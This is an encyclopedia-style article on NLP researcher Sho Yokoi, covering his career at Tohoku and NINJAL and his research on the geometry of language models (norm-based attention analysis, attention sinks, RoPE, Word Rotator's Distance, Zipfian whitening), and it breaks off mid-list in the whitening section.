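# Sho Yokoi: career and research on the geometry of language models

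## Training, posts, collaborators and awards

Sho Yokoi (横井 祥) is a Japanese researcher in natural language processing who studies the geometry of language models, or how the lengths and directions of a model's vectors, and the distances between them, reflect the meaning of words and texts. Since January 2025, Yokoi has been an associate professor at the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (NINJAL) in Tachikawa, Tokyo. Tohoku NLP Group's October 2026 staff list, *Members*, gives NINJAL as Yokoi's main employer and also lists a cross-appointment as associate professor at Tohoku University's Center for Language AI Research.

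Yokoi is also a visiting researcher at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) of the research institute RIKEN, and teaches as a concurrent associate professor at SOKENDAI, a graduate university that NINJAL joined in 2023 with a course in Japanese language sciences. Both secondary posts are listed in *国立国語研究所年報 2024年度* (2026), NINJAL's yearbook for fiscal 2024.

### Four terms

A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. This list is a vector, which has a direction and a length, called the norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and dividing a vector by its norm gives its direction. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), while (6, 8) has the same direction but norm 10. Researchers often compare words by the angle between their embeddings, which ignores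 the norm. A good part of Yokoi's work concerns the information this loses.

The Transformer is the neural network design behind current language models. It is a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. To update token *i*, the model computes an attention weight for each token *j* that it can draw on. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The model then transforms each token's vector, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. A token with a large weight therefore still contributes little if its transformed vector is very short. The norm-based analysis that Yokoi developed with Goro Kobayashi and others starts from this fact.

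### Education

Yokoi studied engineering at Kyoto University from April 2011 to March 2015, earning a bachelor's degree under the supervision of Hisashi Kashima. Yokoi's first papers, written with Kashima and Hiroshi Kajino, were on link prediction rather than language. Link prediction means guessing which connections are missing from a network when only a few are known. Their method factorised the network's incidence matrix, a table of which nodes belong to which links. Yokoi presented it to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2015, and the full version appeared in the *Journal of Information Processing* in 2017.

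By then Yokoi had moved to Tohoku University and begun working on language. Yokoi's personal web page, *Sho Yokoi*, lists a master's degree from April 2015 to March 2017 and a doctorate from April 2017 to March 2020, both in information sciences under Kentaro Inui. *Kentaro Inui*, an undated short biography from Underline, describes Inui as the leader of the Tohoku NLP Group and of a RIKEN AIP team on natural language understanding. Yokoi's later RIKEN affiliation is consistent with this connection.

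Yokoi's doctoral work began with kernel methods, which compare items through a similarity function instead of a fixed list of features. In a 2017 paper with Daichi Mochihashi, Inui and others, Yokoi looked for pairs of substructures in language data that depend strongly on each other, to decide how general a piece of knowledge about events should be. In a 2018 paper with Sosuke Kobayashi, Kenji Fukumizu, Jun Suzuki and Inui, Yokoi proposed a fast way to measure how strongly two rare expressions are associated.

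Yokoi had turned to geometry by August 2019, when he gave a symposium talk on comparing texts by optimal transport, the least total work needed to move one distribution of mass onto another. The talk led to Word Rotator's Distance, a measure of sentence similarity that treats the norm and direction of a word vector separately.

### Posts and grants

Yokoi seems not to have held a separate postdoctoral post. The career entry in the NINJAL yearbook goes straight from the doctorate to an assistant professorship at Tohoku's Graduate School of Information Sciences, 2020–2024, and dates the visiting position at RIKEN AIP from 2020. It gives no months, but researchmap's *横井 祥*, a profile in a national directory of researchers, dates the doctorate to March 2020, so any gap before the assistant professorship lasted nine months at most. The end of the assistant professorship is more certain, because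 the yearbook's list of staff changes shows that Yokoi joined NINJAL on 1 January 2025. KAKEN's *横井 祥*, an entry in Japan's database of public research grants, is consistent with this, listing Yokoi as a Tohoku assistant professor for fiscal 2022 to 2024 and a NINJAL associate professor for fiscal 2025.

Yokoi's time at Tohoku began with a grant from ACT-X, a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The grant ran from 2020 to 2022 under a title that translates roughly as "Connecting the shape of the space in which words are embedded with the meaning of words". According to the summary in Tohoku University's *Details of the Researcher*, word vectors had advanced the field quickly, but there was no settled way to represent or compare anything longer than a word, which made it difficult to detect even a system's fatal errors. Yokoi proposed to trace the geometric properties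 of word vectors back to linguistic properties, and then to use optimal transport to build a measure of sentence similarity that was sensitive to differences in the information sentences contain.

In his progress report for fiscal 2021, *言葉が埋め込まれた空間の形と言葉の意味の接続*, Yokoi highlights three results. Two of them, on how a Transformer mixes context into a word's embedding and on what the norm of a word vector reflects, became long-running lines of work. The third, with Yoichi Ishibashi, Katsuhito Sudoh and Satoshi Nakamura, has had less follow-up. It represents a set of words by a linear subspace, roughly the flat sheet through the origin that their vectors span, and takes its set operations from quantum logic. The method did well at extending a list of words for similar concepts and at estimating how similar two sentences are in meaning.

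Yokoi also shares two larger grants that began in 2022. Fukumizu, the co-author from 2018, leads one, on new data science methods for systems that change over time. The other aims to develop robots that combine common sense written in language with what they observe. A personal grant from JST's FOREST programme followed in October 2024.

Yokoi moved from a computer science faculty to NINJAL, a linguistics institute that the Japanese state founded in 1948 to study the national language. Most of its staff work on grammar, dialects, dictionaries, recorded conversation and the teaching of Japanese. In the staff list for fiscal 2024, only two people have machine learning among their fields, Yokoi and Mochihashi, the co-author from 2017. Both belong to the new Advanced Language Science (E3P) Research Center.

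According to NINJAL's yearbook, *国立国語研究所要覧 2025/2026* (2025), the center was founded on 1 August 2024 with ten members. They included three visiting members, one cross-appointed member (Mochihashi, from the Institute of Statistical Mathematics) and two new recruits, one in natural language processing and one in theoretical linguistics. Yokoi is the natural language processing recruit, hired through an open call. The three Es stand for *electronic*, *evidence-based* and *experimental*, and the P for *prediction*. Kikuo Maekawa, the institute's director-general, writes in the yearbook that large digital collections of language now exist, and that linguistics needs methods that use them, together with experiments, to predict linguistic phenomena as well as describe them.

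The center held its opening ceremony on 3 March 2025. Tohoku NLP Group's *Talk at NINJAL Launch Ceremony and First Research Meeting* (2025) records that Yokoi spoke there on what we can learn about language from a model trained on an entire corpus, a large body of text collected for research. The subject suited the audience because NINJAL is best known for its corpora.

### Collaborators

Nearly all of Yokoi's papers have several authors. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Yokoi was first author of *Word Rotator's Distance* in 2020 and *Zipfian Whitening* in 2024, and last author of all three 2026 conference papers that Yokoi lists. Yokoi's work therefore includes papers that Yokoi wrote and papers that Yokoi guided or joined. For the attention papers in particular, the first author deserves at least as much credit as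 Yokoi.

Goro Kobayashi, Tatsuki Kuribayashi, Yokoi and Inui, always in that order, published four papers between 2020 and 2024 in which they analysed the Transformer component by component. They began with the attention mechanism, added the residual connections and normalisation layers around it in 2021, and then studied the part that outputs the next word in 2023 and the feed-forward blocks in 2024. Kobayashi now works mainly at Preferred Networks and keeps a visiting position at Tohoku. In March 2025, Kobayashi, Yokoi and Benjamin Heinzerling gave a tutorial on how language models work internally at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing.

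Kuribayashi, another member of the group, had a different interest. According to Underline's short biography, *Tatsuki Kuribayashi*, Kuribayashi received a Tohoku doctorate in 2022 and studies whether the field's engineering habits, such as making language models ever larger, also make the models more plausible as models of human cognition. Kuribayashi has since moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Inui has moved there too and keeps a cross-appointment at Tohoku. Inui co-wrote most of the papers from Yokoi's doctoral years, as well as a 2026 study of why averaging word vectors represents a text so well.

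Yokoi's main collaborator on the theory of word embeddings is the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Their joint talks began in March 2020, the month Yokoi finished the doctorate. With Momose Oyama they showed what the norm of a word vector measures, and with Han Bao and Hiroto Kurita they wrote *Zipfian Whitening*, which corrects the spread of word vectors for word frequency. Two further papers apply optimal transport. Hiroaki Yamagiwa led one on sentence similarity, and Ryo Kishino led one on words whose meaning has shifted.

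Bao, whose main post is at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, shares the interest in optimal transport. In 2023 Yuki Arase, Bao and Yokoi used an "unbalanced" form of it to match the words of one sentence with those of another. Ordinary optimal transport has to move all the mass, which requires a match for every word, but the unbalanced form can leave some mass in place, which suits real sentence pairs, where some words have no counterpart. Tohoku NLP Group's *Lectures given at the 28th Annual Meeting of the Language Processing Society* (2022) lists an earlier tutorial by Yokoi on optimal transport and natural language processing. Bao and Yokoi also worked with Makoto Shing, Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba on a 2025 method for transferring the abilities of a large language model to a smaller one.

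### Awards

Most of Yokoi's awards come from Japanese meetings whose papers Yokoi lists as non-refereed. The prize committee is the main check on their quality, so the selection ratio matters more than the name of the prize. The table lists the main awards, with selection ratios where Yokoi's page includes them. "ANLP" is the Association for Natural Language Processing.

| Date | Award | Selected | Subject | First author |
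|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | ANLP annual meeting, top award | 2 of 396 | Sentence similarity by optimal transport | Yokoi |
| March 2020 | ANLP annual meeting, top award | 2 of 396 | Attention analysed by vector length | Goro Kobayashi |
| March 2021 | ANLP annual meeting, excellence award | 8 of 361 | Evening out the spread of word embeddings | Yokoi |
| March 2022 | ANLP journal paper award for fiscal 2021 | – | Influence of single training examples | Sosuke Kobayashi |
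| November 2024 | IBIS workshop, best presentation | 1 of 258 | Zipfian whitening | Yokoi |
| March 2025 | ANLP annual meeting, special committee award | 67 of 765 | Detecting changes in word meaning | Ryo Kishino |
| March 2026 | ANLP annual meeting, excellence award | – | SoftMatcha 2, a search tool for very large corpora | Masataka Yoneda |
| March 2026 | ANLP annual meeting, special committee award | – | Why averaging word vectors works | Tomomasa Hara |

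Yokoi's most striking awards came at the 2020 meeting, where the association gave its top award to two of 396 papers. Yokoi, whose doctorate ended that month, was an author of both. The two papers passed peer review later that year at EMNLP, one of the field's main international conferences. *Zipfian Whitening*, which won the 2024 prize at IBIS, a Japanese workshop on machine learning theory, likewise appeared the next month at NeurIPS, a leading international machine learning conference. The special committee awards are less selective, since about one paper in eleven received one in 2025.

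The journal award went to work by Sosuke Kobayashi, Yokoi, Suzuki and Inui that is separate from Yokoi's research on geometry. They wanted to know how much a model's prediction would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without each example in turn takes far too much computation. Their method uses dropout, a standard technique that switches off part of a network during a training step, so that this part learns nothing from the example used in that step. After training, the method compares the predictions of a part that learned from the example with those of a part that did not, and the difference estimates the example's influence. They tested the method on BERT, a language model, and VGGNet, an image classifier, and found that it made wrong predictions easier to interpret. They also used it to filter training data.

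Tohoku University lists eleven awards for Yokoi from March 2021 to March 2026. Yokoi was first author on two, and students and other colleagues led the rest. Three more awards came in August 2026 from the association's symposium for young researchers. One was a sponsor's prize for work on why "task arithmetic", which adds together the parameter changes from separate training runs, does not always combine the skills a model gained in them. The other two were encouragement awards, for an analysis of attention within sentences and for a geometric description of the space of a model's outputs. Encouragement awards are fairly common at the symposium. In 2024, 23 of 187 presentations received one, including three with Yokoi among the authors.

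## Measuring attention by vector length

In 2019 researchers disagreed over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on how one defines explanation, and that choosing new weights for a single example after training does not produce a rival model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, including Yokoi, pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that a token's contribution depends on the length of its transformed vector as well as on its attention weight.

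### The argument

A Transformer layer contains several attention "heads", which work in parallel. Each head updates token *i* by computing

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the incoming vector of token *j*, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f is a transformation that the head learned in training.

In the usual formula for attention, the head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first and then adding, so Kobayashi and colleagues moved the second matrix inside the sum and made it part of f. The output is then exactly a sum with one term per token, and the length of each term is the weight times the length of f(x).

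Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. The first token matters four times as much by weight alone. If its transformed vector has length 0.1 and the other's has length 2, the contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the second token contributes five times as much.

Measuring contributions by attention weights alone amounts to assuming that all the transformed vectors are equally long. Gradients, a common alternative, also ignore size in simple cases. If b = ka, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a.

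Across BERT's attention heads, the standard deviation of vector length averaged 0.22 times the mean, so a typical vector was between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length. This variation matters because the short vectors are the ones with large weights. If it were random, it would seldom reverse a ranking.

### BERT's separators

BERT places a marker at the start of its input and a separator after each passage. In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues found that these markers, along with commas and full stops, received very large attention weights. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect, and called this a "no-op". They also found that changing the weights on the separators did not affect BERT's predictions of hidden words, which is odd if a large weight means a large contribution.

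Kobayashi and colleagues reran the analysis on the same 992 Wikipedia extracts, which each held two consecutive paragraphs and averaged 122 tokens. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Markers and punctuation generally contributed little when measured by length. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so the heads tended to give larger weights to shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the no-op idea and explains why the separator weights made so little difference. It also suggests that weights mislead most about markers and punctuation, since weight and length do not systematically offset each other for ordinary words.

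Common words also had shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for frequency rank and attention weight. Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Common words thus have less influence in BERT's attention, mainly because their vectors are shorter. Yokoi also found that the length of a word's embedding is related to how informative the word is.

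### Word alignment in translation

The second experiment tested word alignment, the task of matching words in a source sentence to the corresponding words in its translation. Earlier studies had found that a Transformer's attention weights gave poor alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model on proceedings of the European Parliament five times, from different random starts. They then scored its alignments against a hand-made reference, using an error rate from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst).

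At each step, a translation model takes in the English word it has just produced and predicts the next one. The German word that contributes most at that step can therefore be paired with either the input word or the output word. With the output word, the best layer had an error rate of 47.7 when contribution was measured by attention weight and 41.4 when it was measured by vector length. With the input word, the rates fell to 29.8 and 25.0. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

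Vector length gave better results than attention weight in both settings, but the choice between the input and output English word made a larger difference, about 18 points compared with 5. Without a reference alignment, a user cannot tell which layer is best. Picking the layer with the longest average contributions found the best one for the input word, with a score of 25.0 (lower is better), but the same rule picked a layer that scored 83.0 for the output word. Kobayashi and colleagues could not explain the difference.

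Translation models still have the underlying problem. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language tags and punctuation draw heavy attention in NLLB-200, a model for about 200 languages, and that this affects any alignment based on attention weights. The paper filters out those tokens by name, which is simpler than measuring lengths but requires knowing in advance which tokens draw the heavy attention.

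### Extensions to the rest of the Transformer

After attention, the layer adds the token's old vector back in (a residual connection) and rescales the result (layer normalisation). In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) showed that the output of all three steps is still an exact sum of one term per token, plus a constant. This let them measure how much of a token's new vector comes from its neighbours and how much from the token itself. Their "context-mixing ratio" is the length of the neighbours' combined contribution, divided by that length plus the length of the token's own contribution. The table gives the averages for BERT-base and for RoBERTa-base, a similar model, on the Wikipedia extracts.

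| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, by weight | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by length | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention and residual connection, by weight, with equal shares assumed | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual connection, by length | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Attention, residual connection and normalisation, by length | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, which carries much longer vectors than attention produces. This may explain why other researchers could remove many heads, or make their weights uniform, with little loss of performance. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was higher for hidden words (19–30%), which makes sense because BERT has to guess them from context. Context can still matter a lot overall even if the ratio is low in each layer. If the shares simply multiplied, a token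 that kept 81% of itself in each of 12 layers would end with about 8%.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues turned from the lengths of vectors to a direction. They studied the last step of a language model, which turns a vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Just before this step, the model adds a fixed "bias" vector. They removed it and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 because rare words became too likely and common words not likely enough. The bias vector therefore points in a direction that encodes word frequency.

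The effect shrank quickly as models got larger. In the two largest GPT-2 models, the divergence rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so the finding may have little relevance to today's far larger models. Whether weakening the bias was useful also depended on model size. Halving it in GPT-2 large made the generated text slightly more varied and barely changed how well the model predicted human text. In the smallest model, cutting it to 60% made the output much less like human writing, with a similarity score falling from 0.85 to 0.18.

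The feed-forward network, which holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters, was the hardest part to include. It processes each token separately, but by then each token's vector already contains contributions from other tokens, and the network can strengthen some contributions and weaken others. These effects are hard to separate because the network applies a nonlinear function, so its output is not the sum of its outputs for each contribution alone. For example, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged returns 2 for the sum of 3 and −1, but applied to each number separately, it returns 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

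Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues solved this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) with integrated gradients, a method that divides a function's output among its inputs so that the shares add up exactly. For a function of a sum, with zero as the starting point, each input receives credit in proportion to its part of the sum. In the example, the shares are 3 and −1, which add up to the output, 2.

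The study, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, covered 11 BERT and RoBERTa models and the smallest versions of GPT-2 and OPT. The feed-forward network often strengthened the links between pieces of one word or words in a set phrase. This strengthening correlated only weakly with how often the two pieces occur together in text, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.14. The labels for these links are less certain, because a single author assigned them, and only to the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer.

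The steps that followed cancelled much of the network's effect. In most layers, the residual connection added a vector more than twice as long as the network's output. Normalisation then shrank the few coordinates that carried most of the change. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates that normalisation shrinks most, the network's measured effect on the pattern of contributions dropped sharply. In BERT it went from 0.21 to 0.09, and in GPT-2 it almost disappeared, going from 0.15 to 0.02.

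All these models are tiny and old by 2026 standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the decomposition does not depend on a model's size.

### Cancellation and causality

The length of a vector does not depend on its direction, so a map of lengths can show strong influences that cancel out. For example, if two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the map shows two contributions of length 1, although their sum is zero. Maps that show each token separately have this problem. The context-mixing ratio of 2021 avoids part of it by adding up the neighbours' contributions before taking the length.

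Two methods from 2022 built on the same decomposition. GlobEnc, by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, covers more of the layer and combines the layers into one score per token for the whole model, but it still measures length and so has the same problem. ALTI, by Javier Ferrando, Gerard Gállego and Marta Costa-jussà, instead credits a token only if its contribution is closer to the full output than the zero vector is. In the example, both tokens score zero. If a third token contributes (0, 1), the output is (0, 1) and ALTI gives that token all the credit, while measuring by length would give each of the three tokens a third.

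Zero is not obviously the right score, though. Deleting only the contribution (1, 0) moves the output from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), a distance of 1. In general, a term's length is the distance the sum moves when that term alone is deleted. Norm-based analysis therefore measures the effect of deleting one token's contribution, while ALTI identifies which contributions point towards the result. Neither measures the effect of deleting several tokens at once.

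The objection about causes is harder to answer. Deleting a contribution may change the sum but leave the model's prediction unchanged, because later steps can cancel the change. The feed-forward study found this kind of cancellation. To show that a contribution matters to the prediction, one has to change the contribution and see whether the prediction changes.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing the tokens that received the most attention at each step of image generation did not reduce image quality. This is good evidence against judging a token's importance by attention weights, though it does not show that vector length would be a better measure.

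A long contribution may also carry no information about the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements showing that the tokens that receive the most attention often add nearly the same vector to every other token, so the vector works as a constant. When researchers tested this idea by giving models an explicit constant to attend to, the excess attention moved there from the first token.

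### Attention sinks in current models

BERT's separators were early examples of what researchers now call attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the attention whatever their meaning. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token of the text. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, using models trained on controlled tasks. In one, the sink's transformed vector shrinks towards zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing, as with BERT's separators. In the other, the vector keeps a normal length and the sink sends real content to the other tokens. Norm-based analysis can tell the two kinds apart even when their attention weights look alike.

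*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) examines how sinks arise at the first token. Yokoi is not an author, but Kobayashi is the last author, and two of Yokoi's co-authors at NINJAL, Go Kamoda and Yuji Yamamoto, are also authors. The paper also covers "massive activations", a few extremely large coordinates that often appear in the vectors of the same tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that sinks and massive activations occur together largely because of how modern Transformers are designed.

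The title refers to rotary position embedding (RoPE), the most common way of giving a language model information about word order. An attention head computes how much attention one token gives another by comparing a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. RoPE rotates each vector by an angle that grows with its token's position. At 10 degrees per position, the vectors for tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, a difference of 20. The difference is also 20 degrees for positions 103 and 105, which are the same distance apart.

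*What are you sinking?* (2025) attributes the sink to RoPE, arguing that the first token has an advantage because its rotation is zero. A weakness of this argument is that a rotation of zero cannot be special in itself, since shifting every position by the same amount would leave all the comparisons unchanged. Kiya and colleagues tested the idea by giving the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. Their sink score is the share of heads in which a token receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In Llama-2 the score went from 0.931 to 0.927, and it did not fall substantially in any of the five models. They changed only the key, so RoPE could still play some part through the query.

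Their own explanation starts from the fact that a token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token therefore has to give all its attention to itself, so its attention output is its own transformed vector, unmixed with any other. To test whether this produces a sink, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself. Its sink score rose from below 0.01 to between 0.47 and 0.84 in four of the models, and massive activations appeared too. Doing this in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the effect. In the fifth model, Mistral, the score rose only from 0.04 to 0.15, but Mistral hardly has a sink at the first position unless the text opens with the special start marker, so there was less of a sink to explain.

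The researchers also produced the unmixed state without changing the attention, by feeding the models one word repeated many times. This makes the transformed vectors identical, so mixing them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers inserted a different word near the start, the sinks and massive activations remained up to and including that word but faded after it. The pattern was clear in three models, weaker in Mistral and nearly absent in Pythia.

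The repeated words also show a limit of the context-mixing ratio. If a token spreads its attention evenly over ten copies of one word, including itself, the ratio for attention alone is 90%. Yet the output is the same as if the token had attended only to itself. Kiya and colleagues would like a continuous index of mixing that accounts for how similar the vectors are, which lengths alone cannot measure.

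### A position paper on RoPE

Yokoi criticizes RoPE in another paper, *RoPE Is Not a Proper Relative Position Embedding*, written with Yui Oka and Kyosuke Nishida. Tohoku NLP Group announced in September 2026 that NeurIPS had accepted it for its Position Paper Track, which is for papers that argue for a point of view.

The title of *Rethinking RoPE* (2025) disputes the standard description of RoPE. The paper gives the property behind that description: rotating a query and a key by their respective positions gives the same dot product as rotating only the key by the difference. This can be written as (Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk), where Rₘ is the rotation for position *m*. Position therefore affects the dot product only through how far apart the two tokens are.

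That identity does not guarantee that a model can distinguish between distances. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE distinguishes neither positions nor tokens in long contexts provably* that the attention score can stay the same when a token moves to another position or a different token replaces it. Adjusting RoPE's main setting, its base, reduces one problem but worsens the other. Oka and Nishida had already studied RoPE in long texts. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) found in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that several models develop one RoPE dimension with an unusually large norm, and that switching off rotation in the slower-rotating dimensions below it hardly affected performance.

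## Length, direction and word frequency in embeddings

Yokoi has also studied what the length of a word's own embedding means. Most of this work uses static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The standard ones are GloVe, word2vec and fastText, which all learn a word's vector from the words that appear near it in large amounts of text.

### Word Rotator's Distance

In 2015 Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced Word Mover's Distance, which compares two sentences by optimal transport. Each word gets an equal share of its sentence's mass, and moving mass between two words costs the straight-line distance between their vectors. In *Word Rotator's Distance* (2020), Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues objected that this distance mixes up two things. They argued that the length of a word vector reflects how much the word matters in a sentence, while its direction reflects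 what the word means. For two vectors of lengths λ and λ′ at an angle θ,

distance² = (λ − λ′)² + 2λλ′(1 − cos θ)

Two words with similar meanings can therefore be far apart if one vector is much longer. In word2vec, the straight-line distance from "noodle" is 3.39 to "snack" and 3.52 to "pho", a Vietnamese noodle dish. By angle alone, "pho" is closer, at 0.43 compared with 0.58 for "snack".

Word Rotator's Distance uses length as mass and angle as cost:

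WRD(s, s′) = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ (1 − cos θᵢⱼ)

Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from word *i* of one sentence to word *j* of the other. The total mass leaving word *i* must equal its share of the summed vector lengths in its sentence, λᵢ/Σλ, and the total arriving at word *j* must equal the corresponding share in the other sentence. If a sentence has two words with vectors of lengths 1 and 3, they carry a quarter and three quarters of the mass, whereas Word Mover's Distance would give each a half. Word Rotator's Distance gets its name because turning one direction into another is a rotation.

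Yokoi and colleagues first tested the two assumptions separately. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and compared the similarities between sentences with human ratings. Setting all the word vectors to the same length lowered the correlation (times 100) from 54.2 to 46.3 for GloVe, from 72.4 to 63.2 for word2vec and from 70.4 to 56.3 for fastText. For pairs of single words, the angle between the vectors matched human ratings better than the straight-line distance.

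They then compared the distances themselves on the development set of STS-B, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings.

| Method | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Mover's Distance | 65.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Word Mover's Distance, common words given less mass | 75.4 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Word Rotator's Distance | 67.7 | 70.9 | 69.3 |
| Word Rotator's Distance, converted vectors | 76.9 | 76.0 | 77.6 |

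Yokoi and colleagues based the "converted" vectors on the best sentence-vector methods of the time. They noticed that these methods amount to changing each word vector and then adding up the results, so they made the same changes before computing the distance. The changes remove directions that most words share and shorten the vectors of common words.

Separating length from direction gained 2 to 5 points, and converting the vectors gained another 5 to 9. Word Mover's Distance came within 3 points of the best scores once common words were given less weight. So much of the improvement comes from weighting words well, and the raw lengths are only rough weights. On the STS-B test set, Word Rotator's Distance with unconverted GloVe vectors scored 54.0, while Word Mover's Distance scored 70.1 after the researchers deleted very common words.

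Plain averaging beat Word Rotator's Distance on SICK-R, another set of sentence pairs. Yokoi and colleagues suggest that a single vector may be enough when a task depends on the general topic. They left out BERT because its vectors did poorly on these tasks without further training.

*Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2024), led by Ryo Kishino, also uses optimal transport, matching vectors for individual uses of a word in older and newer texts. Because the transport is unbalanced, an excess or deficit at a particular use can indicate a change in meaning. An earlier method could only compare groups of uses.

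### Length and information gain

The paper on Word Rotator's Distance used vector length as a sign of a word's importance without explaining why the two should be related. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) derived an explanation for skip-gram with negative sampling, the method behind word2vec. This method trains two vectors for each word, *u* for the word itself and *v* for its role as a neighbour of other words. It trains them to distinguish a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words, so a large dot product between one word's *u* and another word's *v* means that the second word is a likely neighbour of the first.

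A word such as "the" can appear next to almost anything, so seeing it barely changes which neighbours one should expect. Oyama and colleagues measured this change by the KL divergence between the word's neighbours and the words of the whole corpus:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

This is the word's information gain. Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, equally common overall. A word that appears equally often with both has a gain of 0, and one that appears with only one of them has a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. In the researchers' corpus, "the" had a gain of 0.04, while "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, had 10.31.

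Their main result is

2 KL(w) ≈ ‖G^½ (u_w − ū)‖²

where ū is the average word vector, weighted by frequency, and G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, which describes how they spread. In other words, after centering and rescaling, the squared length of a word's vector is about twice its information gain.

The derivation starts from a perfectly trained model, for which p(w′|w) = ν q(w′) exp(u_w · v_w′). Here q is the distribution that the random words come from, and ν is the number of random words per real neighbour. Distributions of this form belong to an exponential family. The KL divergence between two nearby members of such a family is about half the squared distance between their parameters, with G setting the scale in each direction. Oyama and colleagues assumed that the overall word distribution is also a member and showed that ū approximates its parameters.

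No real model is perfectly trained, and the approximation for nearby distributions should be least accurate for the words with the largest gains. The relationship was still strong in an English corpus of 17 million words. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, information gain accounted for 83% of the variance in squared length, even without the centering and rescaling. Two simpler measures, the entropy of a word's neighbours and the logarithm of its frequency, each accounted for about 40%. On a Wikipedia corpus, the relationship appeared after 100 training passes through the text but not after 10.

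### Correcting for rarity

Rare words can seem informative by chance. If a word occurs ten times and the researchers count ten neighbours on each side, it has at most 200 neighbours, too few to closely match the distribution of words in the whole language. To estimate this error, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times. Shuffling destroys any real link between neighbours, so any information gain that remains comes from the small sample. They subtracted the average over the ten shuffles from each word's information gain. Retraining embeddings on every shuffled corpus would have taken too long, so for squared length they subtracted the third percentile among words of similar frequency.

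Proper nouns should be more informative than verbs. A random proper noun scored higher than a random verb on squared length 66% of the time before the correction and 84% after it. For information gain, the figures were 65% and 83%.

Another test used pairs such as "cat" and "munchkin", a breed of cat, in which the more general word should have the shorter vector. Comparing uncorrected lengths identified the general word in 94% of pairs when it was the more common word, but in only 25% when it was the rarer one, so uncorrected length mostly reflected frequency. After the correction, the figures were 76% and 62%. Their average rose from 59% to 69%, the best result of any method in the comparison. Length therefore contains information about meaning beyond word frequency.

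### Zipfian whitening

Researchers often improve embeddings by centering them, which means subtracting their mean, and then whitening them so that they spread equally in all directions, a property called isotropy. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the usual mean weights every word in the vocabulary equally, even though in English "the" makes up about 6% of running text and "isotropy" about 3 words in 100 million. The title refers to Zipf's law, which describes how a few words account for much of a text while most words are rare.

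Their method weights each word by its frequency p(w):

1. Compute the weighted mean, Σ p(w)**w**, and subtract it from every vector.
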